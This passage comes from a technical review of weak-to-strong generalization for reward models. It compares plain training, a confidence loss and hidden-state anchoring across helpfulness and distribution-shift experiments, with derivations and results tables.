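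Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in classification, the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the weak labels as they are reduces that disagreement, which lowers the limit on how much the student can improve on the supervisor.

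### The bound says nothing about other data

Every term in the misfit bound is an average over the student's training distribution $P$. A small example shows what can happen on other distributions. Suppose the correct rating for every answer is 0.5. The supervisor rates short answers correctly but gives long ones 0.9. Half the training answers are long, and the student can only give every answer the same rating. It learns to give 0.7, the average of its labels.

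| Data | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: half long, half short | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Target: all long | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Target: all short | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

On the source, the bound holds exactly, since 0.08 minus 0.04 is 0.04. The same student gains three times as much on one target and does worse than its supervisor on the other. The proof fails on the targets because the student minimised its disagreement with the supervisor only on the source. Measuring disagreement on the targets would not distinguish the two outcomes, since it is 0.04 on both. A theory of transfer has to describe how the source and target differ, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) does for a change in the proportions of groups.

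### Plain students on other helpfulness data

For preference data, the best evidence comes from the three helpfulness datasets of Le and colleagues. The table gives the plain student's gains, meaning its accuracy minus the weak supervisor's, in percentage points. The last column gives the gain on the target for the strong ceiling, which learned from the source's gold labels.

| Models | Source | Source gain | Target | Student's target gain | Ceiling's target gain |
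|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 8.02 |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | UltraFeedback | 4.80 | 9.61 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 3.50 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | UltraFeedback | 4.98 | 5.96 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 1.74 | HelpSteer3 | 5.79 | 6.78 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 1.74 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.60 | 2.53 |
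| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −1.03 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | UltraFeedback | 0.17 | 4.46 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 0.45 | HelpSteer3 | 5.57 | 3.72 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 0.45 | UltraFeedback | 5.15 | 6.65 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | −0.41 | HelpSteer3 | 3.61 | 2.52 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | −0.41 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.37 | 0.90 |

Eleven of the 12 gains on the helpfulness targets are positive, and the exception is a loss of one test pair. The plain student did not fall below its supervisor on any harmlessness target. Much of the variation in the helpfulness gains is between targets. All four gains on HelpSteer3 and three of the four on UltraFeedback are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but none of the four on Anthropic Helpful is. The largest and smallest Llama gains, 5.79 and 0.60, come from the same student, so its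 source gain of 1.74 could not have predicted both.

The ceiling, a large model trained on gold labels, also tends to beat the small supervisor by several points on unfamiliar data, which helps to explain why students often gain more on the target than on the source. Much of the student's lead may therefore come from the larger model's ability to apply what it learned to new data, rather than from anything specific to weak supervision. For Qwen, the average target gain is 2.6 points with weak labels and 2.9 with gold labels, so the weak labels lower the gain only slightly. For Llama, the averages are 3.7 and 6.1.

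Most of Llama's shortfall comes from using HelpSteer3 as the source. The student trained on it gained 1.46 points on Anthropic Helpful, while the ceiling model, trained on gold labels, gained 8.02, so better labels might help a great deal. They would probably not improve Qwen's transfer between the same two datasets, because even the ceiling model did slightly worse than the supervisor. Qwen's plain student had already failed on HelpSteer3 itself, where the ceiling model finished 3.49 points above the supervisor.

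### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

Plain training has a different problem when the shift comes before the labelling. Jeon and colleagues found that students fell below their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, a result that combines two sets of runs. In one, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image network, with its standard ImageNet training. The student recovered 74% of the gap on clean images, but its PGR was negative for 6 corruptions. In the other, they reset AlexNet's final layer and trained it again, and the printed PGR was negative for 14 corruptions. The negative value for fog looks like a misprint, because the student's printed accuracy is slightly above the supervisor's.

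The losses were small, at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy in the second set of runs, and occurred where the labels were very poor. For five of the corruptions with losses, the supervisor labelled fewer than 10% of the images correctly. *Trust Functions* (2026), drawing on earlier research, makes the stronger claim that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training entirely under distribution shift.

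The misfit bound allows any supervisor, including one trained on other data, and here the student trains and is tested on the same distribution. But the bound's other conditions do not hold. The task is classification, scored by accuracy. Even the strong model trained on correct labels was right on only about 31% to 60% of corrupted images, so the true labels were probably far from anything it could represent.

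Natural shifts gave similar results. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, the plain student raised accuracy from 43.8% to 46.8% on wildlife photographs from new camera locations and from 66.9% to 67.8% on tissue slides from new hospitals, but lowered it from 26.2% to 25.7% on satellite images from new periods. Its average PGR was 1.8%, compared with about 61% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where all the data came from one distribution.

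Results under distribution shift were better for text. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student recovered 10.9% of the gap, compared with 31.0% without the shift. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen student recovered 30.4%, compared with 52.6%. As in the preference experiment, the student had more training data in the shifted runs. In the medical exam experiment, the supervisor answered 25.7% of the questions correctly, and students with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters answered 26.0% and 27.6% correctly. Across all the shifted text-classification runs, the plain student beat its supervisor by 0.3 to 4.6 points.

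## Adding a confidence term to the loss

Plain training pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels even where the labels are wrong and the student is right. Burns and colleagues tried to offset this with an auxiliary confidence loss, a second term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. The term gave them their best results on language benchmarks. Results have been much less consistent on smaller models and on unfamiliar data.

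### How the loss works

As before, let $q$ be the supervisor's probability that response A is better, and $p$ the student's. The method first hardens the student's prediction, which means rounding it to a definite choice $h$. This is 1 if $p$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. The loss on a pair is

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(q,p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(h,p)$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(a,p) = -a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p)$ is the cross-entropy from plain training. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own choice counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives plain training. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms combine into one:

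$$L_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl((1-\alpha)q+\alpha h,\; p\bigr)$$

In effect, the student trains on a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own choice.

Suppose the weak label gives A a probability of 0.3, so the supervisor favours B, while the student gives A a probability of 0.8. With $\alpha$ and the threshold both at 0.5, the student's choice hardens to 1 and the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Plain training would pull the student down to 0.3 and reverse its choice, but the confidence loss pulls it down only to 0.65, so it still prefers A. The pull is also weaker, because the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores is the student's probability of A minus the target, which is 0.5 in plain training and 0.15 here. A student that gave A a probability of 0.6 would move up to 0.65, away from the supervisor.

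This calculation doesn't depend on which response is really better. If B is better, the supervisor was right, and plain training would have corrected the student that began at 0.6. The confidence loss preserves that student's mistake and makes it more certain. A student that began at 0.2 would have a target of 0.15, so the same weak label can leave two students preferring different responses, depending on which one each preferred when the term took effect.

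We should therefore expect the confidence term to help if the student is already more accurate than the supervisor, that is, if it is right in more than half of their disagreements.

With a threshold of 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.5 or above, the target always falls on the student's side, however certain the supervisor is. A pair's label can weaken the student's preference on that pair but cannot reverse it, although training on other pairs still can. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, to a maximum of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This warm-up lets the student learn the task from the labels before its own choices gain weight. It probably matters more for a reward model whose scoring layer starts untrained, because its first choices are close to random.

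Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch (the group of examples processed in one training step) so that exactly half of the student's predictions hardened to 1, rather than fixing it at 0.5. If the student is slightly biased towards one class, this makes it harder for training to amplify the bias until the student gives the same answer everywhere. In the worked example, if the batch's threshold were 0.85, the prediction of 0.8 would harden to 0 instead of 1, and the target would be 0.15. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing usually made little difference, though it helped significantly in a few settings.

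Splitting the batch in half assumes that the two classes are equally common, so the two responses in each preference pair need to be listed in random order. If the preferred response always came first, half of the student's choices would be hardened to the wrong answer even if it judged every pair correctly.

### Other methods with the same name

Papers also use "confidence" for quite different methods. Burns and colleagues tried confidence thresholding, which keeps the loss unchanged and discards the examples the supervisor labelled less confidently. Xu and colleagues switch between two forms of cross-entropy depending on how far the supervisor's label is from 0.5. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tried a "confidence window", which leaves out examples on which the student is already confident.

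| Method | Whose confidence | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Student's | The target for every example |
| Confidence thresholding | Supervisor's | Which examples the student trains on |
| Confidence-adaptive cross-entropy | Supervisor's | The form of the loss for each example |
| Confidence window | Student's | Which examples the student trains on |

The distinction between the first two matters most because their results differ. Burns and colleagues tested thresholding by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. Le and colleagues' helpfulness supervisors are 69% to 77% accurate on their own datasets, so thresholding would probably add little there.

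Le and colleagues define one baseline as plain training with an auxiliary confidence loss, but they also call it "confidence-based filtering" when they discuss the results. Their timings support the definition. One run took 3.48 minutes, compared with 3.62 for plain training, and a method that discarded most of the data should have been much faster. Their results are therefore most likely for the confidence loss, although their list of training settings gives no value for $\alpha$.

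### The record on familiar data

In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. On many of the datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training. The loss also helped little or did harm on some datasets where larger models performed worse than smaller ones even with gold labels. Burns and colleagues got their best results in chess and reward modelling from other methods.

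On the language tasks, the confidence term worked as intended. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. They also overfitted less. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, choosing the stopping point with gold labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points to PGR in plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Burns and colleagues then made imitation trivially easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% to zero with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The confidence term can only strengthen what the student already predicts, and in this test the student could simply copy the supervisor's answer from the prompt.

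EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. Their version of the loss, called log-confidence loss, keeps $\alpha$ at 0.5. Because they process examples one at a time, they set the threshold at the median of the latest 32 predictions. They scored each model by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and left out four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect.

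The log-confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets. EleutherAI considered this weak evidence, because one-sided tests on the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Counting wins gives stronger evidence, because if each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, the log-confidence loss would win on 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. The gap between the two results suggests that on the five datasets where the log-confidence loss did worse, it fell behind by more than it typically gained on the others. That makes it a poor choice for someone who has one dataset and cannot check the result.

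In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) compared several losses on three question-answering datasets, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with each of two supervisors of different strength. One alternative was reverse KL, the $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ loss mentioned earlier. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend it for weak labels in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, where they argue that it makes the student less sensitive to the supervisor's doubtful predictions. With two possible answers, reverse KL is still lowest when the student matches the label, so the student's target always favours the same answer as the supervisor's label.

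| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's accuracy | Plain student | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% |

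The confidence loss beat plain training in four of the six comparisons, and reverse KL beat plain training in all six. Reverse KL's gains were mostly small, from 0.4 to 2.1 points, while the confidence loss changed results by between -3.7 and +4.3 points. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained without the confidence term was already 13 points ahead of the supervisor on SciQ, where the term helped most. On BoolQ that student was only one point ahead, and adding the term pushed it below the supervisor. We would expect this if the term amplifies whatever lead or deficit the student has.

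### Transfer between helpfulness datasets

The next table compares the two kinds of student on Le and colleagues' helpfulness transfers, in percentage points. The last column shows how far the strong ceiling, trained on the source's gold labels, is ahead of the plain student on the same target.

| Models | Source → target | Plain target gain | Target gain with confidence term | Difference | Ceiling's lead over plain student |
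|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 8.06 | +6.60 | 6.56 |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 4.80 | 7.64 | +2.84 | 4.81 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 3.83 | −0.76 | −1.09 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 4.98 | 4.74 | −0.24 | 0.98 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 5.79 | 3.39 | −2.40 | 0.99 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 1.93 |
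| Qwen | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −1.58 | −1.54 | −0.99 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 0.17 | 4.40 | +4.23 | 4.29 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 5.57 | 6.78 | +1.21 | −1.85 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | 5.15 | 4.92 | −0.23 | 1.50 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 3.61 | 1.42 | −2.19 | −1.09 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 1.37 | 3.26 | +1.89 | −0.47 |

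The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 shows that a method can reduce accuracy on the source dataset and still improve it on others. With the confidence term, the student scored 2.12 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 3.83 points below the plain student, but it beat the supervisor by 8.06 points on Anthropic Helpful and 7.64 on UltraFeedback. Its NTS, which deducts the 2.12-point shortfall, was 5.94 and 5.52 on those two datasets, compared with 1.46 and 4.80 for the plain student. Someone comparing the methods only on HelpSteer3 would have chosen plain training, which produced the less accurate model on both other datasets.

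With the other two Llama sources, the confidence term lowered accuracy on the source and on both targets. Over all 12 transfers, it did better than plain training on five and worse on seven. The mean difference is +0.76 points but the median is −0.24, because a few large gains outweigh many small losses in the mean.

Most of these differences are small enough to be sampling noise. Three clearly exceed the thresholds given earlier for a single comparison (about 3 points on HelpSteer3 and 2 on the other tests). All three favour the term and have HelpSteer3 as the source. Qwen's 1.89 points on Anthropic Helpful is borderline. Only Llama's 6.60 points on Anthropic Helpful and Qwen's 4.23 on UltraFeedback meet the stricter standard for scanning a whole table.

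A second test also makes Llama's gain on UltraFeedback look less certain. Le and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The HelpSteer3 student picked the top response 47.1% of the time with the confidence term and 45.2% without it. But its pairwise accuracy in this test was only 0.95 points higher with the term, a third of the difference in the main results.

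The Anthropic Helpful result has some independent support. Le and colleagues froze the HelpSteer3-trained Llama models and used HelpSteer3's gold labels to train a linear probe on each, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations. On Anthropic Helpful, the probes were 59.0% accurate for the model trained with the confidence term and 55.1% for the plain student. On HelpSteer3, the plain student did slightly better, with 71.1% against 70.2%. Theאterm therefore changed the representations themselves, in the same direction as the reward models' scores.

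The size of the gain may depend on how far the ceiling was above the plain student, which the last column of the table gives. In the three cases with clear gains, the ceiling led by more than 4 points. In the other nine, it led by less than 2 points or trailed, and the term changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +1.9 points. The term seems to have recovered accuracy that the student had lost by training on weak labels, so there was little to recover where even gold labels from the source would not have helped on the target.

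This pattern calls for some caution. The last two columns both subtract the plain student's score, so a plain run that scored low by chance would raise both. Test-set noise alone can't explain differences of 4 to 6 points, but all three differences come from one source dataset, HelpSteer3, and the cause could be something particular to it.

The advantage also almost disappears across all 24 transfers, because the confidence term did slightly worse on average than plain training on the harmlessness data. Overall, it raised mean target accuracy by 0.1 points, which is well within the noise, and lowered mean source accuracy by 0.55 points.

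### When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues tested the original version of the confidence loss in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, where the shift comes before the labelling. The table gives the PGR for each method, along with the difference in accuracy because some of the gaps are small.

| Data | Student | Plain PGR | PGR with confidence term | Difference in accuracy (points) |
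|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shifted* | | | | |
| Wildlife photographs | DINO | 4.2% | 6.5% | +1.15 |
| Tissue slides | DINO | 2.5% | 5.9% | +1.07 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | DINO | −1.3% | −4.0% | −0.93 |
| Amazon reviews | Llama, 8 billion | 10.9% | 0.5% | −0.41 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen, 7 billion | 30.4% | 17.6% | −0.57 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen, 14 billion | 49.7% | 48.0% | −0.15 |
| Medical exams | Meditron, 7 billion | 17.9% | 30.5% | +0.30 |
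| Medical exams | Meditron, 70 billion | 17.5% | 17.2% | −0.03 |
| *Not shifted* | | | | |
| ImageNet photographs | DINO | 61.0% | 68.1% | +1.43 |
| Amazon reviews | Llama, 8 billion | 31.0% | 17.3% | −0.21 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen, 7 billion | 52.6% | 27.4% | −0.43 |

(DINO is an image model pretrained without labels. Meditron is a language model adapted to medicine.)

The confidence term beat plain training on three of the eight shifted tests. On Amazon reviews it also did worse without a shift, so unfamiliar labels cannot be the main reason it failed there. The fall in PGR from 10.9% to 0.5% amounts to only 0.41 points of accuracy, because the supervisor's accuracy was only 4 points below the ceiling.

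Jeon and colleagues also averaged results over several datasets for eight other pairs of models. The term did better in all four image pairs and worse in all four language pairs, though by at most 1.6 points of PGR in the language pairs. This is odd because the method first succeeded on language tasks, and it suggests that the type of data is a poor guide to whether the term will help.

Changing the supervisor can reverse the term's effect even on the same data. In the main runs, the term raised accuracy on wildlife photographs from 46.8% to 48.0%. When Jeon and colleagues used supervisors with different network designs, it lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 45.2%. On satellite images, the term lowered accuracy in all three sets of runs. The plain student in the main runs classified only a quarter of the satellite images correctly, so most of the choices that the term reinforced were wrong. However,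 low accuracy does not reliably predict that the term will do harm, since the smaller medical student was about as inaccurate and did no worse with the term.

Adjusting the weight automatically does not solve the problem. Jeon and colleagues tested an adaptive version of the loss, originally designed for image models, and it did worse than plain training on six of the eight tests under distribution shift.

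### Can anyone predict when it will help?

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence term helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor. EleutherAI compared its models with those in the 2023 study by assuming that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that rough rule, EleutherAI's student used about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor. The ratio is 64 for the Llama pair of Le and colleagues and about 22 for their Qwen pair, while the OpenAI models spanned a factor of ten million in compute. Based on the 2023 results, we would expect little effect at these smaller ratios, and most of the later tests found little. EleutherAI therefore warned that its weak results might not apply to larger models.

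However, a large gap between supervisor and student is not enough for the confidence term to help. Lang and colleagues used two supervisors, and on BoolQ the term hurt performance with GPT-2, the weaker one, but improved it with the stronger one.

The student's existing lead over its supervisor is a more direct test, because it shows how often the student is right when the two disagree. If $D$ is the share of pairs on which they disagree, the student is right in this fraction of the disagreements:

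$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\text{source gain}}{2D}$$

On HelpSteer3, a gain of 1.71 points and the earlier estimate of 19% disagreement imply that the plain Llama student was right in about 55% of its disagreements with its supervisor. Reinforcing the student's answers in those cases would be only slightly better than choosing between the two answers at random. If GPT-2 and its student disagreed on 30% of SciQ questions, the student's 13-point lead would mean that it was right in 72% of those disagreements.

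This explains the GPT-2 results on SciQ and BoolQ, but not those on the helpfulness data. Le and colleagues trained three plain Llama students on that data. The one trained on Anthropic Helpful had the largest source gain, 3.13 points, yet the confidence term still lowered accuracy there. The calculation applies to the student at the end of the warm-up, when its own choices start to carry full weight, but published accuracies come from the end of training. A developer with some gold source labels could measure the lead at the end of the warm-up.

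Another candidate is how much the two models' judgements differ before weak-to-strong training begins. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures this similarity for 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and tests whether it predicts how much the student improves. Every student in that experiment trained with the confidence loss, so the results cannot show when plain training would have done better.

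In the helpfulness data, the best indicator of whether the confidence term will help on transfer is the ceiling's lead over the plain student on the target, but measuring it takes gold labels from both the source and target datasets. Anyone with enough gold labels on the target can test directly whether a student trained with the term does better. Source results alone would not have been enough to predict the term's effect. The plain Llama student gained similar amounts on HelpSteer3 (1.71 points) and UltraFeedback (1.74 points), but adding the term raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 6.60 points when the source was HelpSteer3 and lowered it by 0.35 points when the source was UltraFeedback.

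## Anchoring the strong model to its pretrained state

A confidence loss changes what the student learns from each label, whereas anchoring limits how far training can move the student's internal representations from their pretrained state. The idea is that a pretrained model already has general features for judging responses, and that fine-tuning on one source distribution damages some of them.

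### How fine-tuning can distort features

This idea comes from work on image models trained with correct labels. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning changes every layer, while linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. Averaged across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the training distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted distribution (59% against 66%).

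A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and the correct output is *a* + *b*. Pretraining has produced a feature equal to *a* + *b*, and a new final layer multiplies it by a weight that starts at zero. In the source data, *b* is always zero.

Linear probing raises the final weight to 1, which makes the model correct for every input. Fine-tuning also changes the feature, but examples where *b* is zero can change only the coefficient of *a*. With very small training steps, the feature becomes 1.27*a* + *b* and the final weight becomes 0.79. The output is therefore *a* + 0.79*b*, which is correct on the source distribution but wrong whenever *b* is not zero.

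Kumar and colleagues proved, for a simplified network, that fine-tuning has this problem throughout training, so early stopping does not remove it. Even when they used target test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on the targets, against 67.1% for linear probing. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network averaged 68.9%. But fine-tuning alone beat linear probing on the two targets designed to resemble their sources closely, and it could also do better when the pretrained features were poor.

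Reward models may suffer the same damage, because their scoring layer starts untrained. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by keeping the language model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers take the same hidden states as input, which are the vectors the network computes for each token. An extra loss trains the output layer to generate the preferred responses, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text.

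With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the source from 72.1% to 73.2%. On two unfamiliar tests, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8% and from 71.2% to 73.4%. Freezing the model and training only a scoring network on top gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests, including 63.8% on the source, so the pretrained features needed some adaptation.

Yang and colleagues used ordinary preference labels but also tested a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Their reward model still performed better than the others when used to select responses or train a model. A supervisor with 74% accuracy makes about as many mistakes, but unlike random flips, its mistakes follow patterns that a student can learn.

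### The anchoring loss

Le and colleagues preserve the hidden states more directly, by penalising the distance between the student's and those of the original model. For each training pair, the method works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the strong model from before training, called the reference.
2. Run the student and the reference on the prompt with response A, then on the prompt with response B.
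3. Take the hidden states from the last layer of both models.
4. Apply a mask that leaves out the prompt tokens and any padding, so that only response tokens count.
5. Calculate the squared distance between the two models' hidden states, averaged over the response tokens and over the numbers in each vector.
6. Add the distances for the two responses, multiply by a weight λ, and add the result to the plain loss.

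If $R$ is the set of response tokens, $d$ the length of each vector, and $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ the two models' hidden states at token $t$, the distance for one response is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{d\,|R|}\sum_{t\in R}\bigl\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\bigr\rVert^2$$

and the loss on the pair is

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\,q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)+\lambda\bigl[D(x,A)+D(x,B)\bigr]$$

The penalty does not use the supervisor's labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. In Yang and colleagues' method, a wrong label would train the model to generate the worse response.

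Le and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, which makes the penalty very small unless the hidden states change a lot. If every number in every hidden-state vector changed by 1, the penalty would add 0.0002 to a loss of around 0.6. If every number changed by 10, it would add 0.02. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the usual size of a model's hidden states, so the same value may restrain Llama and Qwen by different amounts.

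The "pretrained" reference model has also had further training. For Llama, it is the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Anchoring may therefore preserve some of what that later training taught the model about good responses.

The method closely resembles an earlier one that Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues proposed for image models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023). They penalised the same kind of squared distance, using features from several layers. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on satellite images and measured how well linear probes on its features could classify eight other datasets. Plain fine-tuning lowered the probes' average accuracy by 5.7 points, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 0.9. Accuracy on the satellite images was nearly the same for both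 (98.8% and 98.5%). The penalty used only satellite images, but it also kept the model's features for other kinds of image close to the originals.

When Le and colleagues timed one comparison, anchored training took 4.11 minutes, 14% longer than the 3.62 minutes for plain training. Peak memory use did not rise, which suggests that they did not load a second large model. LoRA makes it possible to recover the reference model without a second copy, because switching off the added weights turns the student back into the reference. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes this trick for a related penalty.

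The timing probably comes from a brief trial, since it is too short for three epochs on UltraFeedback's 26,874 training pairs, which would take a single GPU several hours. Running the reference should add roughly a quarter to a half to the computation in each training step, so the overhead of a full run may exceed 14%. The reference is not needed after training, so the finished reward model takes no more computation to run than one trained without it.

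### Results on the helpfulness datasets

The table gives the anchored students' gains over their weak supervisors, in percentage points. The last two columns compare each target result with those of the plain student and the student trained with the confidence term.

| Models | Source | Source gain | Target | Target gain | Compared with plain | Compared with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
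| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 3.57 | Anthropic Helpful | 8.19 | +6.73 | +0.13 |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 3.57 | UltraFeedback | 7.93 | +3.13 | +0.29 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 3.39 | HelpSteer3 | 2.08 | −2.51 | −1.75 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 3.39 | UltraFeedback | 5.61 | +0.63 | +0.87 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 2.32 | HelpSteer3 | 6.01 | +0.22 | +2.62 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 2.32 | Anthropic Helpful | 4.41 | +3.81 | +4.16 |
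| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.61 | −2.57 | −1.03 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 0.33 | UltraFeedback | 4.69 | +4.52 | +0.29 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 2.75 | HelpSteer3 | 8.96 | +3.39 | +2.18 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 2.75 | UltraFeedback | 5.73 | +0.58 | +0.81 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 0.87 | HelpSteer3 | 3.28 | −0.33 | +1.86 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 0.87 | Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | +1.76 | −0.13 |

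Le and colleagues report conflicting values for two of these results. In their main results, Llama's source gain on UltraFeedback is 2.32 and Qwen's gain from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3 is 3.28, but their full list of accuracies implies 2.90 and 2.52. The table uses the main results, partly because two of their later experiments repeat the accuracy behind 3.28. Using the other values would not change how the methods rank in either case.

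Anchoring did better than plain training in nine of the 12 transfers, with an average improvement of 1.6 points over all 12. The median improvement was 1.2 points, so the average does not depend only on a few large gains, whereas the confidence term's average did. Five improvements and one decline (Qwen's, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful) exceed the thresholds for a single comparison. Three of the improvements (6.73, 4.52 and 3.81 points) also meet the stricter standard for scanning a whole table.

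All six anchored students also beat both their supervisors and the plain students on the source. Their average lead over the plain students was again 1.6 points. Source accuracy is the clearest advantage of anchoring over the confidence term. When Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the two methods produced almost the same target gains, but the anchored student was 5.7 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 itself.

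Llama's worst result came from training on Anthropic Helpful and testing on HelpSteer3, where the anchored student still beat its supervisor but scored 2.51 points lower than the plain student. That difference is just inside the range that chance could explain. The same transfer gave Qwen its best result, a gain of 8.96 points, so the pair of datasets alone does not determine whether anchoring works.

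Across all six datasets, Le and colleagues count anchoring as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with plain training, the confidence term and a method that improves the labels. That total is made up of 10 of 12 comparisons on source gain, 13 of 24 on target gain and 18 of 24 on net transfer. The target gain and net transfer scores often coincide.

The average across all 24 transfers is better evidence. Anchoring raised mean target accuracy by about 1 point over plain training, even though it helped less on the safety data. This gain is probably larger than the sampling noise in these six test sets.

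### A missing comparison with gold labels

On half of the helpfulness targets, the anchored student was more accurate than the strong ceiling, even though the ceiling was trained on the source's gold labels. The largest lead was 5.2 points, for Qwen trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3. The ceiling was trained without anchoring, so the two models differ in both their training labels and the use of anchoring.

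Le and colleagues estimate that weak labels reduce target accuracy by an average of only 0.23 points for anchored students, compared with 1.15 for plain students. They calculate this loss by subtracting the student's accuracy from the ceiling's. But the loss may be smaller for anchored students partly because anchoring itself raises accuracy, in which case it could have raised the ceiling's as well. A strong model trained on gold labels with the anchoring penalty would settle this, but their experiments do not include one.

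Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would do better than the ordinary ceiling, because protecting the hidden states improved their reward models' performance on unfamiliar data without any weak supervisor. Anchoring may therefore improve reward models in general, rather than specifically correcting for weak labels. Developers would still benefit, but the improvement would be weaker evidence of how strong models overcome weak supervision.

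### Simpler ways to limit fine-tuning

If the benefit comes from changing the model less, there are easier ways to do that. Le and colleagues tested four of them on Llama trained on HelpSteer3:

- Weight interpolation trains the student as usual, then keeps only part of the change in its weights.
- Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out source data stops improving.
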